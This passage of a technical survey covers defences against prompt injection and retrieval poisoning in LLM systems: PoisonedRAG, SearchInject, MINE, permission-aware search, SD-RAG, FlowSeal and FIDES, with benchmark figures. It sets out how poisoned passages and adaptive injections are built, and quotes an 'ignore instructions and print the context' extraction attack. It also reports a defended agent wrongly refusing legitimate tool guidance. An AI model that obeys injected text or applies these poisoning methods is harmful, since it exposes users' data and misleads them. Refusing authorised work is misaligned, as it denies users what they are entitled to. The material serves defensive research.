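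This intervention provides causal evidence that a probe alone cannot, but it does not show that layer 24 makes the decision, because the signal was already present in the input from earlier layers. The evidence is weakest for retrieval. In 600 prompts with injections inside simulated search results, the replacement worked at most 43.3% of the time, and replacing with random numbers of the same overall size worked equally well. A smaller pilot reached 95.5% using states from direct attacks, so the same mechanism may be involved. However, Wen and colleagues found much weaker effects in reasoning models and agents.

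### Full reading, usefulness and adaptive attack

A developer's marks on the supplier's chunk are only more tokens in the same sequence, so the context keeps its untrusted label however clear the marks are. A readable warning signal does not enforce a boundary, and neither does a late layer where researchers can intervene.

Marking can make a harmful influence less likely. If each injection succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

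1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. An adaptive attacker should need fewer, because they can use each failure to improve the next attempt.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) assumes that the attacker chooses which content an agent's model treats as an instruction and when the model obeys it. Under that assumption, marking that leaves the text readable offers no guarantee, since the model can recover the words and follow them. Dongol proves, however, that if software revokes every tool an injection could call before the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores them, injections add no leaks beyond those of the planned task. The proof covers agents with a fixed plan and injections that make a single tool call. The drawback is that an agent that loses its email tool this way cannot reply to the message it has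 just read.

Defenders of marking can answer that letting the model read retrieved text in full keeps the system useful, and the measurements mostly support them. Dong and colleagues attached a safety reminder to every tool result in tests of six models. The share of ordinary tasks completed changed by less than 5 percentage points in each model, and sometimes rose. Attack success fell from 34.6% to 0.1% on Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2% to 18.2% on Qwen3-8B, but rose slightly on the smallest model. By comparison, Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks completed.

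That comparison tested the reminder only against fixed attacks. *MINE* (2026) tested two kinds of written warning on question answering, using an attack that imitated the document's topic. The attack succeeded 61% of the time against one warning and 80% against the other. With longer documents, it succeeded more than 97% of the time against both. The researchers designed this attack to beat their own filter, so one aimed at the warnings might have succeeded more often.

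Training the boundary into a model can also make it less useful. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) reports that SecAlign++, a newer version of SecAlign, lowered the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks a Gemma model completed by 7 percentage points. In one example, the user had authorised a password change and told the agent to finish it alone. The original model fetched the verification code with its tools, but a defended model stopped and asked the user for it. Training had taught the model to resist directions in tool results without teaching it to act on legitimate ones.

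Their alternative aims for

B_θ(c̃) ≡ B_θ₀(c)

where c is a clean context and c̃ is the same context with an injection. The defended model θ should have the same chances of completing the user's task and the attacker's on c̃ as the original model θ₀ has on c. To approach this, Dhouib and colleagues record the probabilities that the original model gives to each next token in the clean context, then train a copy to reproduce them whether or not the injection is present. The training tasks include many in which the agent must act on legitimate guidance from a tool. On the Gemma model, this cut attack success from 39.5% to 1.0% and lost only 1 point on ordinary tasks.

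That avoids most of the loss of usefulness, but the attacks were again fixed in advance and not tailored to the defended model. Attacks of that kind succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, and an adaptive attack later succeeded 96% of the time.

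## Screening search results before the model reads them: SearchInject and MINE

Marking leaves the attacker's words in the context, whereas a screen tries to remove them after the search and before the model reads the results. Unlike permission-aware search, a screen judges each text by its content or its fit with the question. Text that passes enters the context in full and can influence the model as much as it could without the screen. Rejecting a text also discards anything useful in it.

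### What a planted passage has to achieve

*PoisonedRAG*, first posted in February 2024, sets two conditions for a planted passage. Under the retrieval condition, its embedding must be close enough to the question's for the search to return it. Under the generation condition, a model that reads only this passage should give the attacker's answer. The two can conflict, because a bare copy of the question matches it perfectly but contains no answer. The attack therefore joins two pieces of text:

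P = S ⊕ I

I is the false claim and S is text that helps the search find it. The researchers had GPT-4 write claims of about 30 words and checked that each produced the wrong answer when used alone. On the NQ questions this took fewer than two attempts on average. An attacker who knows nothing about the search engine can simply use the question itself as S. Testing the pieces separately on NQ gave these results:

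| Planted text | Share of the five retrieved texts that were planted | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False claim only | 48% | 69% |
| Question and false claim | 96% | 97% |

On HotpotQA, another set of questions, the false claim by itself filled 99% of the retrieved places and succeeded every time.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, later measured a much lower success rate on NQ, 62% with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model. They attribute the gap mainly to the change of model, which they made because PaLM 2, used in the original test, was no longer available. In the original collection, most questions retrieved only one text that gave the correct answer. When the researchers added more such texts, the success rate fell to 11%, and when they added even more, it fell to 3%.

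Adding correct texts is less effective against attacks that rely on a single strong passage. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adding correct texts to HotpotQA cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 83% to 1%, but the paper's own one-passage attacks still succeeded 74% of the time. A company also can't count on having several correct documents about every question, because many facts about a supplier or a contract appear in only one file.

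### SearchInject: withholding whole pages

Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, measured how often a page with an injected instruction gets into the context and how much a screen harms ordinary searches. They used SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts with claims to check against them. For each of 300 test claims they built four planted pages:

- A title-stuffed page repeats the claim's main terms in its title and first sentence.
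- A doorway page opens with a summary written for the claim, then gives the instruction.
- A near duplicate copies most of a relevant abstract and adds the instruction.
- A hidden-metadata page puts the claim's terms in fields that the search engine indexes, while its visible text stays fairly natural.

The screen examines the 100 top candidates and computes three signals for each. Relevance, r, comes from the search engine. Abuse, a, reflects signs of search spam such as repeated terms, copied text and suspicious markup. Instruction likelihood, i, depends on how closely the wording resembles an instruction. A logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, combines them into a risk score between 0 and 1:

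s = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

The function σ maps any number into that range, and b and the β weights come from training. The total weight on i is β₃ + β₅r, so the same instruction-like wording can raise suspicion more on a page that closely matches the query. But Zhou and colleagues did not test a version without the two product terms, so it is unclear whether those terms help.

The researchers used a separate set of claims to choose the threshold that caught the most planted pages while withholding no more than 0.5% of clean candidates. The software then keeps the first ten pages on the list that don't score above the threshold, in their original order.

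| Search method | Planted page in the top ten, no screen | With screen | Clean ranking quality, no screen | With screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 94.1% | 15.8% | 0.660 | 0.658 |
| Hybrid | 91.6% | 15.1% | 0.461 | 0.459 |
| Latent semantic analysis | 84.5% | 13.8% | 0.300 | 0.299 |

The screen barely changed ranking quality, measured by NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top. On the test claims, the screen withheld 0.59% to 0.65% of clean candidates, slightly above the limit. Doorway pages were the hardest to stop, with 21% to 23% still reaching the top ten.

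These figures apply to an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence, because Zhou and colleagues fixed the pages in advance. All four constructions also appeared in the training data, although the test used new claims and new kinds of injected instruction. The researchers had no reliable record of who had written each page, so they used overlap with other texts as a rough proxy. Adding a marker for each page's simulated source caught every planted page in the calibration data, but the marker came from the benchmark itself and they left it out of the main model. Real provenance data might help, but this test can't show how much. Their tests included latent semantic analysis, an older method that infers similarity of meaning from which words occur in the same documents, but not the neural embedding search that most RAG systems use.

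The study also doesn't show that the screen prevents hijacking. In a follow-up with 104 planted pages, the screen removed the instruction from 83 contexts, but the two small models tested had no confirmed hijacks even without the screen.

### MINE: selecting spans inside the retrieved text

A page can contain both the answer and an injection, but SearchInject can only keep or drop the whole page. *MINE*, from Qualcomm's AI research group, cuts the retrieved text into spans of one or more sentences, at least 50 characters long, and passes the model only the spans that are close to the question and to one another. The method assumes injected text is close to neither, so it needs no examples of attacks.

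If C′ is a candidate set of spans, MINE looks for the set that maximises

MI(q, C′) − α Var(C′)

MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Under a simplifying statistical assumption, *MINE* computes it from embeddings:

MI(q, C′) = −½ log(1 − cos(q, m)²)

Here q is the question's embedding and m is the average of the selected spans' embeddings, rescaled to length 1. For positive similarities, this is another way of expressing cosine similarity, since it rises whenever the cosine does. It does not measure whether a span helps answer the question.

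The variance is the average squared distance of the span embeddings eᵢ from m:

Var(C′) = (1/|C′|) Σ ‖eᵢ − m‖²

The constant α, set to 0.4, controls how strongly MINE penalises spans that are far apart.

Checking every subset of n spans would take 2ⁿ evaluations, so *MINE* gives each span a weight, starting at 1/n. In each of 20 rounds, it shifts the weights in the direction that most improves the objective, then corrects them so that none is negative and they still add to 1. It keeps the 5 spans with the largest weights from a short context, or 40 from a long one. It puts the highest-weighted spans first because models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input.

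The main test used 694 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with contexts that were either single paragraphs or about 4,000 words long. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, with the fixed attacks averaged over five styles:

| Context and attack | Correct answers, no defence | Correct answers, MINE | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, MINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, none | 92.5% | 92.2% | – | – |
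| Short, fixed | 39.4% | 91.9% | 70.5% | 0.6% |
| Long, fixed | 29.9% | 89.3% | 75.5% | 0.4% |
| Short, adaptive | 13.7% | 85.5% | 90.2% | 4.8% |
| Long, adaptive | 2.9% | 65.1% | 98.9% | 23.2% |

Most of the protection came from choosing spans close to the question. When the researchers kept only the five spans most similar to it, the fixed attacks on short contexts succeeded 7.6% of the time. Removing the variance penalty also made a clear difference, raising attack success from 0.5% to 12.0% on a smaller Llama model.

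The adaptive attack is the one that beat the written warnings described earlier. The attacker knew the algorithm and its settings, and put the instruction and its on-topic disguise into one span, so MINE could only keep or drop both together. The attacker also planted two such spans, one at each end of the document, to get two chances. The attack still failed more than three-quarters of the time on long contexts, but MINE's only protection was a similarity judgment that the attacker could study and imitate.

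*MINE* also screened the results of agents' tool calls. Here the software kept the spans in their original order, because reordering would have scrambled lists and structured data. On Llama-3.1-70B, attack success fell from 96.5% to 2.1%, but the share of responses in a valid format also fell, from 98.8% to 90.2%. That share barely fell on Qwen3-30B, so the size of the drop depends partly on the model.

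### A relevant lie and an indirect truth

Injected text often is off-topic, since an advertisement for shoes has little to do with a question about architecture. A false answer to the same question is a different matter. Suppose an employee asks who approved the design of the harbour bridge, and the search returns three sentences:

- The approval record: "The chief engineer approved the harbour bridge design in March 2017."
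- The staff list: "Maria Lopez was chief engineer from 2015 to 2019."
- The planted sentence: "Peter Hall approved the harbour bridge design."

The right answer requires the approval record and the staff list together. Assume that the question has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), that the approval record and the planted sentence, which are about the same thing, both have (0.8, 0.6), and that the staff list has (1, 0). If there is room for two sentences, MINE's objective gives these scores:

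| Pair | Mutual information | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval record and planted sentence | 1.27 | 0 | 1.27 |
| Approval record and staff list | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Planted sentence and staff list | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.52 |

The pair that leads to Peter Hall scores higher on both terms of the objective, because the planted sentence is closer to the question than the staff list is and fits better with the approval record. With room for five spans, all three sentences would be kept and the model would have to choose between two names. In a long document, though, many other sentences about the bridge could take the staff list's place.

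The published tests don't cover this case. *MINE* is meant to stop injection and acknowledges that poisoned passages are built to match the question's topic. Its SQuAD test draws on 900 questions and includes only those that a single span could answer, so high accuracy on it is weak evidence of how well the method handles answers that have to be pieced together.

SearchInject doesn't select the pages closest to the question, so it would probably keep the staff list if the search ranked it high enough. But the planted sentence contains no instruction and few signs of spam, so the screen is unlikely to reject it. Zhou and colleagues' study excludes attacks that only change an answer's stance.

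Attackers can make poisoned text fluent as well as relevant. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes an attack that trains a language model to paraphrase a malicious document so that it moves closer to the question but keeps its content, and penalises the model for copying the question. *Architecture Matters* (2026) describes a one-passage attack, CorruptRAG-AK, whose text reads like an encyclopaedia entry. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. With the filter, PoisonedRAG's success rate on NQ fell only from 62% to 60%, and CorruptRAG-AK's rose from 88% to 89%.

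A detector trained to find instructions has the same weakness. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a small model to read the question and the retrieved text together. It detected 99.4% of attacks in a test set from the same generator as its training data, but only 2 of 300 PoisonedRAG passages. Nothing in the wording of the sentence about Peter Hall shows that it is false. To detect that, a system would need to use information about who wrote it or compare it with other sources, as Cordon-MAS does with extracted claims.

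### Rejecting planted pages without losing useful ones

Partial versions of Zhou and colleagues' screen show how the choice of signal affects both sides of the trade-off. The figures are averages over the three search methods.

| Screen | Planted page in the top ten | Loss of clean ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse signals only | 14.4% | 0.111 |
| Instruction signal only | 41.7% | 0.007 |
| Combined | 14.9% | 0.001 |

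Screening for spam signals alone stopped about as many planted pages as the combined screen but harmed ordinary searches far more, because an honest page may also repeat its key terms or quote another document at length. The comparison is rough because Zhou and colleagues did not set the three screens to reject the same share of clean pages.

Instructions are also common in legitimate documents. Rai cites "Delete all previous output", which belongs in a disk-utility manual but not in a news story. Prompt-Guard-86M, a public detector from Meta that received only the retrieved text, caught 90% of the attacks in his test but flagged 69% of the benign texts. His own model, which also received the question, flagged 2.6% of them. It classified both contexts correctly in 75% of 120 pairs where the same sentence was harmless in one context and malicious in the other.

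Errors add up when an answer depends on several documents. If a screen wrongly rejects each honest document with probability f, and the errors are independent, all m documents that an answer needs survive with probability

(1 − f)ᵐ

If errors are independent, the chance that screening wrongly rejects none of three documents is about 98% at SearchInject's error rate of roughly 0.6%, but only 3% at a rate of 69%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Zhou and colleagues warn that a low average error rate can hide repeated rejection of one publisher, so a company could lose every page from the same equipment manual.

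TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to how the model answers, can block poisoning but can also make correct answers less common. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on NQ from 62% to 5% and raised correct answers from 27% to 68%. With another attack, Phantom, TrustRAG lowered correct answers from 99% to 82%. Phantom never succeeded even without a defence, so this drop gives a rough idea of TrustRAG's effect when there is nothing to stop.

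An attack success rate alone would not reveal that loss. It can also count failed attacks as successes, because many tests only check whether the attacker's answer appears in the response, even if the model mentions it to reject it. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared responses to the same questions with clean and poisoned documents, with and without defences. They found that defences can prevent some attacks yet introduce the attacker's answer in other cases, and that defences can rank differently depending on whether a test counts mentions or endorsements of that answer.

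## Searching documents that different people may read

Besides keeping planted text away from the model, a company's search system has to keep genuine documents from people who aren't allowed to read them. In EchoLeak, the employee had permission to open every file at risk. But many systems search a single collection for people with different permissions, and a confidential salary file may be the best match for a question from someone who isn't allowed to open it.

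### Relevance and authorisation

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorisation gap. They consider tenants, meaning departments or customers that share one system. When user u asks question q, a secure search of the collection D may return only

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

where θ is a relevance threshold and P is the access policy. Similarity search deals with the first condition and ignores the second. A better embedding model doesn't close the gap, because it also gets better at finding another tenant's documents.

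Arceo and Narsing's design has three layers. In policy-aware ingestion, the software tags each new document with its owner's attributes, and every chunk inherits the tags. In retrieval gating, the software checks whether the user may search a given store, then compares the tags on each chunk with the user's attributes. In shared inference, all tenants use the same language model, which costs far less than running one for each. Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may leak anything in its context, so the first two layers must finish before the model reads anything. The checks run on the server because a user's own software could skip them.

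The test of the design used three invented departments with 100 documents each. In 300 probes, a user from one department searched for another's documents. Without gating, 98% to 100% of the probes returned at least one forbidden chunk, and with gating none did. Another 90 probes contained injected commands, such as a claim to have a different role. Without gating, 62% to 80% of these retrieved forbidden text. With gating none did, because the check depends on who is asking, not on how the question is worded. Gating added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took several seconds to answer.

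Arceo and Narsing tested their own open-source framework. If the tags are right and the code works, the rule guarantees a result of zero, so the test is better evidence that they implemented the rule correctly than that a real company's tags would be accurate.

### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose the software retrieves the ten best chunks, but the user is allowed to read only two of them. If it filters after the search, only those two are left, even if dozens of permitted chunks ranked just below the top ten. If it searches only the permitted chunks, it returns ten.

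Filtering afterwards works better if the software fetches extra candidates. Suppose it needs k chunks and fetches αk. According to *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), it ends up with fewer than k exactly when the forbidden share of the candidates exceeds

1 − 1/α

If k is 10 and α is 5, the software fetches 50 candidates and the limit is 80%. With 40 forbidden candidates it still has ten chunks, but with 45 it has only five. A low average share of forbidden documents doesn't prevent this shortfall, because forbidden documents tend to cluster by subject. An employee who is allowed to read most of the company's files could still get almost no results about executive pay.

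Arceo and Narsing measured how much recall is lost when a system fetches five times as many candidates as it needs and then removes those the reader isn't permitted to see. They used recall@5, the share of relevant permitted chunks that appear in the final five.

| Chunks in the collection | Recall@5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

Databases that filtered during the search had a recall of 1.000 at every size. The fall in recall is probably steeper than it would be in most real collections, because documents from different departments are easier to tell apart than synthetic ones.

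*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a study of agents' stored memories, found no difference in recall between filtering before ranking and filtering after it. Its software fetched 20 items, which never included enough forbidden ones to crowd out the rest. Searching without a filter put forbidden items in 82% of contexts, and filtering before ranking raised recall by 0.298 over that search. Isolation through permission checks can therefore improve retrieval, because forbidden documents no longer displace permitted ones.

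The cost is mostly in speed. A large vector database doesn't compare the question with every chunk. It typically follows links between similar chunks, and links to forbidden chunks waste effort. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, estimate that the list of candidates must grow by a factor of

λ = ⌈|D| / |D_r|⌉

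where |D| is the number of chunks in the index, |D_r| is the number that role r may read, and the brackets mean rounding up. A role that may read a tenth of the index needs a list ten times as long. Building a separate index for each role avoids this but stores every shared chunk several times. Han and colleagues group the chunks by exactly which roles may read them, then copy or merge groups within a storage limit. In tests where each query came from a single role, their main method was 2.24 to 5.60 times faster than one earlier system and 8.69 to 42.61 times faster than another.

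Whether it is faster to filter documents by permission before or after searching depends on how much of the collection the user may read. Lu et al. (2026), in *An In-Depth Study of Filter-Agnostic Vector Search on a PostgreSQL Database System*, measured queries per second at 95% recall and found that filtering first was faster when few items passed the filter, while searching first was faster when many did. Han and colleagues also found that one shared index with filtering afterwards is more efficient for users who may read most of the collection.

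It isn't always clear whether a product filters during the search or after it. Arceo and Narsing recommend pgvector, an extension for the PostgreSQL database, as one of the tools that can filter during the search. *Building An Integrated Vector Database System in PostgreSQL* (2026) describes pgvector as filtering after it has scanned the index. A company's searches could therefore leak nothing and still miss permitted documents, without any error message.

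Filtering late also carries security risks. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 RAG defences, cites a study in which fetching first and checking permissions later exposed forbidden text in 86.1% of queries. Late filtering alone can't explain that figure, since Arceo and Narsing's late filter leaked nothing. A late filter has to run before the model or the user receives any results. Even then, response times and relevance scores can reveal what hidden records contain, as *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) shows for ordinary database and text searches. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) adds that the order of the results can carry information if the ranking used forbidden content, an implicit flow of the kind Denning described. Its design uses labels to decide access before fetching any content.

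### SD-RAG: redacting part of a document

A permission filter either admits a chunk or withholds it. But one paragraph of a medical record might contain both a patient's name and treatment advice that would be safe to share. Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *SD-RAG*, remove the sensitive parts after the search and before the answering model reads the text. The owner of the documents writes rules in ordinary language, such as an instruction to hide patients' names. The system then works in four steps:

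1. When it indexes the documents, the software attaches each rule to a fixed number of chunks whose embeddings are most similar to the rule's.
2. When a question arrives, the software retrieves the relevant chunks, collects the rules attached to them and keeps the highest-ranked ones.
3. A redacting model applies those rules to the retrieved text, without seeing the question.
4. The answering model receives the question and the redacted text.

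A user can still write a question that hijacks the answering model, but that model can reveal only redacted text. The redacting model can replace sensitive phrases with placeholders or rephrase the whole passage.

Al Masoud and colleagues compared both methods with a baseline that gave one model the original text, the rules and the question together. The privacy score is the share of relevant rules that the answer complied with. The completeness score measures how well the answer covered the facts in a reference answer that was safe to disclose. In the attack, the user told the model to ignore its instructions and print its whole context.

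| Method | Privacy, no attack | Privacy, attack | Completeness, no attack | Completeness, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 0.502 | 0.199 | 0.689 | 0.583 |
| Rephrasing | 0.729 | 0.585 | 0.622 | 0.584 |
| Placeholders | 0.827 | 0.779 | 0.598 | 0.582 |

Placeholders greatly improved privacy and lowered completeness by about 0.09. Even without an attack, though, answers broke about 17% of the relevant rules. The system can miss a rule whose embedding isn't close enough to the right chunk, or the redacting model can overlook a phrase. The score may also miss some leaks, since it is based on particular words, such as a doctor's name, and a passage can identify someone without them. The test used short synthetic articles and two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models might redact better.

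Liu and colleagues report a similar weakness in a filter that used AI to infer which documents suited a user's role. It had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, of 0.89, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. Inferring permissions from meaning makes the most sense when nobody has recorded them, as with the individual sentences that SD-RAG redacts.

A system can also reveal private information even when it redacts the text correctly. Al Masoud and colleagues imagine a police database that hides the names of people who committed minor offences. Someone who knows that the database contains only one John Doe asks what he did, and the system answers that a man didn't pay for parking. The search used the hidden name to find the record, so the asker learns that the man is John Doe.

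Keeping the question out of the redacting model's prompt protects the model from manipulation by the user, but not by anyone who can add a document. Al Masoud and colleagues assume that only trusted people can write to the collection, and they acknowledge that a malicious chunk could otherwise disable the redaction. The original private text would then reach the answering model, and a user could ask for it. They did not test this attack. Redacting each chunk separately might limit the damage, but it would weaken rules that apply only when several chunks are read together. Those rules are one reason they redact after retrieval.

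### FlowSeal: judging what an output reveals

FlowSeal checks text when it is about to leave the system. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, consider a personal assistant that is allowed to read private records and an outsider who tries to extract them. In their main example, Jane's assistant has access to Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants to know it. In one attack, Emily shares a page of true and false entries about Mark and asks the assistant to delete the false ones. The assistant writes nothing sensitive, but Emily learns which entries are true by seeing which ones remain. In another attack, she asks the assistant to fill in its part of a shared document.

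Shim and colleagues tried these attacks on an assistant whose prompt told it to get consent before answering any request for information. It leaked 75.6% of the sensitive items in the clean-up attack and 52.2% in the shared-document attack. The prompt failed because the model often treated the requests as ordinary work and didn't start the consent procedure.

In FlowSeal, code outside the model intercepts every tool call. Sensitive records carry labels that identify their owners. The code tracks them conservatively, treating every registered record as a possible source from the start, and a summary of several records inherits the restrictions on all of them. The assistant may send content c to destination d only if

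ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d) or declassify(c, d) = SAFE

Here ℓ gives the label, and ⊑ means "is no more restrictive than". Recipients the owner trusts pass the first test, and the code always blocks blacklisted recipients. For everyone else, a separate model compares the protected records with the proposed output and returns only SAFE or BLOCKED. This model doesn't receive the conversation, so Emily's cover story can't influence it directly.

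FlowSeal needs this judge because of label creep. The labels alone would block even a reply that gives Emily general advice on supporting Mark as a co-parent and mentions only local support groups. Labels based on which documents influenced the reply could also avoid such false blocks, but FlowSeal keeps the broad labels and has a model judge the content. Shim and colleagues measured the judge's contribution by replacing it with a fixed answer. The leaks are from the shared-document attack.

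| Judge | Sensitive items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always blocks | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Always allows | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Model decides | 0.5% | 72.4% |

The 0% is an extreme case. Every recipient in the test was unknown, whereas a real assistant would have some trusted contacts, and the records' owners ignored all requests for consent. The ordinary tasks also required no private information. In a separate test, outsiders had a legitimate reason to see the records and the owner was ready to consent. FlowSeal's assistant shared the records in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under four prompt-based defences. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the assistant asking for consent less often. The judge reduced one kind of false block, but legitimate sharing remained difficult.

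The proof that protected records cannot reach unauthorised recipients explicitly excludes cases where the judge wrongly answers SAFE. With FlowSeal, the clean-up attack leaked 2.3% of the sensitive items, and attacks from another benchmark leaked 3.3%. The judge can miss a paraphrase or block a harmless message that mentions a record by name. If nobody registered a record, the judge has nothing to compare the output with. FlowSeal released a health detail in one case for this reason. In a small trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the clean-up attack leaked nothing under FlowSeal, compared with 34.7% under a defence that only advised the assistant, but the trial counted only facts that appeared word for word.

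An attacker could also split one fact across several messages that each look harmless alone. The judge doesn't see the conversation, but it does read the protected records and the proposed output, and either could contain an instruction to answer SAFE. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model, so their leak rates don't show how often such an instruction would work.

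## A planner that hides untrusted text: FIDES

FlowSeal's judge reads private records but can answer only SAFE or BLOCKED. FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft in 2025, restricts answers in a similar way so that an agent can respond to an email its planner never reads. It adds labels to Willison's dual-model pattern. These labels determine which actions the software permits and which text it hides from the planner.

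### From a tool result to an action

The planner starts with a context labelled trusted and public, because Costa and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the user's request, the system prompt or the descriptions of the tools. It then works in a loop:

1. A tool returns its result with labels attached, either one for the whole result or one for each field. An email's sender address might be trusted, since mail servers can authenticate it, while its subject and body are untrusted.
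2. The software compares each label with the label of the context. If adding a field would make the context's label more restrictive, the software stores the field and gives the planner a variable name such as #read_emails_0.body. The planner sees all other fields directly.
3. The planner decides what to do with a hidden field. It can pass the variable to another tool unread, or use a tool called query_llm to ask a quarantined model about the contents, which puts the answer in a new variable. It can also open the variable with a tool called inspect, but the context then takes on the variable's label.
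4. When the planner requests a tool call, the software replaces the variable names with their contents and checks the labels against a policy. It runs the tool only if the check passes.

A simpler design, which Costa and colleagues call a variable-passing planner, hides every result. FIDES gives the same protection but hides less. For example, a record from a trusted company database stays readable, and once the context is untrusted, there is no reason to hide more untrusted text.

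A tool call carries one label for the decision to make it and a separate label for each argument. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a summary of three emails. The planner decides to make the call in a trusted context, but the summary is untrusted. A policy can require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient and still accept an untrusted message.

The paper's basic policy for consequential actions is stricter. It requires the call and all n arguments to be trusted:

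ℓ_call ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

A separate confidentiality policy lets the agent send data only if everyone who will receive it is among its authorised readers.

### A meeting request as one bit

Costa and colleagues work through a request to read the top three emails, check whether one asks for a meeting and, if so, create the calendar event. Suppose one email proposes meeting on Friday at 3 pm with Alice and Charlie.

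1. The planner fetches the emails, and the software hides them in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request, and allows only a yes or a no.
3. The planner inspects the answer, which is yes.
4. The planner asks the quarantined model to extract the event details in a fixed format. This answer stays hidden.
5. The planner calls set_event with the variable that holds the details.

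The planner receives only the word "yes". Constrained decoding enforces this by restricting the quarantined model to tokens that fit the required format. Even if an email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the quarantined model can't pass that text to the planner.

The answer is still untrusted, so the basic policy would block set_event after the planner had inspected it. FIDES therefore adds a type to each label and orders the types by how much information they can carry:

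yes or no ⊑ list of options ⊑ free text

A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no as the basis for an action while rejecting untrusted free text. This is a form of endorsement. An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits:

| Answer the planner may inspect | Possible values | Maximum information | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit | Cause or prevent one action |
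| One of eight actions | 8 | 3 bits | Choose among eight listed actions |
| 100 characters of letters and spaces | 27¹⁰⁰ | About 475 bits | Write the planner a new instruction |

The paper's own list has three options (schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward an email), which amounts to about 1.6 bits.

Limiting the number of bits restricts how much information an attacker can pass to the planner, but not how much harm that information can do. In another of the paper's examples, the user wants a hotel booked if its rating is above 4. The planner receives only a true-or-false answer, but anyone who can plant a false high rating in the data can trigger the booking.

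The types also don't record how many questions have been answered. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million cases, yet the join of twenty yes-or-no labels is still a yes-or-no label. A policy meant to limit an attacker to a few bits would also have to limit the number of questions.

The event details in the example can be free text, but only set_event receives them, so they can't redirect the planner. They can still put a false time or an unwanted guest in the calendar.

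### Tasks that depend on the data

The planner had to inspect an answer because the right action depended on what the emails said. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a final response solve it whatever the data turn out to be. Let D be the set of possible states of the user's data, and S(d) the set of action sequences that solve the task in state d. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

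⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

Otherwise, the task is data-dependent. Sending the top three emails to a colleague is data-independent, because the planner can fetch them and pass on the variable. Sending a summary is also data-independent, although a quarantined model has to write it. The meeting task is data-dependent, because whether to create an event depends on whether the mailbox contains a meeting request.

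If the planner receives the same input for both mailboxes, it has no basis for acting differently, so it will get one of them wrong. It needs at least one bit to tell them apart, or log₂ n bits if the data could require n different plans. A data-independent task needs none, because the planner can choose its actions before anyone reads the emails.

Costa and colleagues sorted the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo this way. They found that 5% of the office workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks were data-dependent, compared with 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the tasks in the chat application Slack.

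### Results on AgentDojo

To measure security, Costa and colleagues paired each user task with every attack goal in the same environment. They assumed that the attacker who wrote the injected text knew which tools the agent had. All results are averages over five runs.

AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore covered every attack in the test, which a company labelling its own data could not count on. The researchers also left out constrained decoding because they found it unnecessary for most of the tasks, so the experiments test the hiding and the policy checks, but not the typed answers in the meeting example.

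The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there are no attacks, averaged over the four environments. The averages are calculated from the paper's tables. The basic planner puts every tool result straight into its context.

| Planner | GPT-4o, no checks | GPT-4o, with checks | o1, no checks | o1, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84.3 | 41.9 | 84.0 | 44.4 |
| Variable passing | 46.5 | 45.9 | 18.1 | 20.2 |
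| FIDES | 60.6 | 50.0 | 77.6 | 60.8 |

With GPT-4o, the policy checks halved the basic planner's utility, because one untrusted result can block many later actions. FIDES lost less utility and scored 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner. With o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, FIDES's lead grew to 16 points. Costa and colleagues attribute the improvement to o1's greater ability to use variables and the quarantined model.

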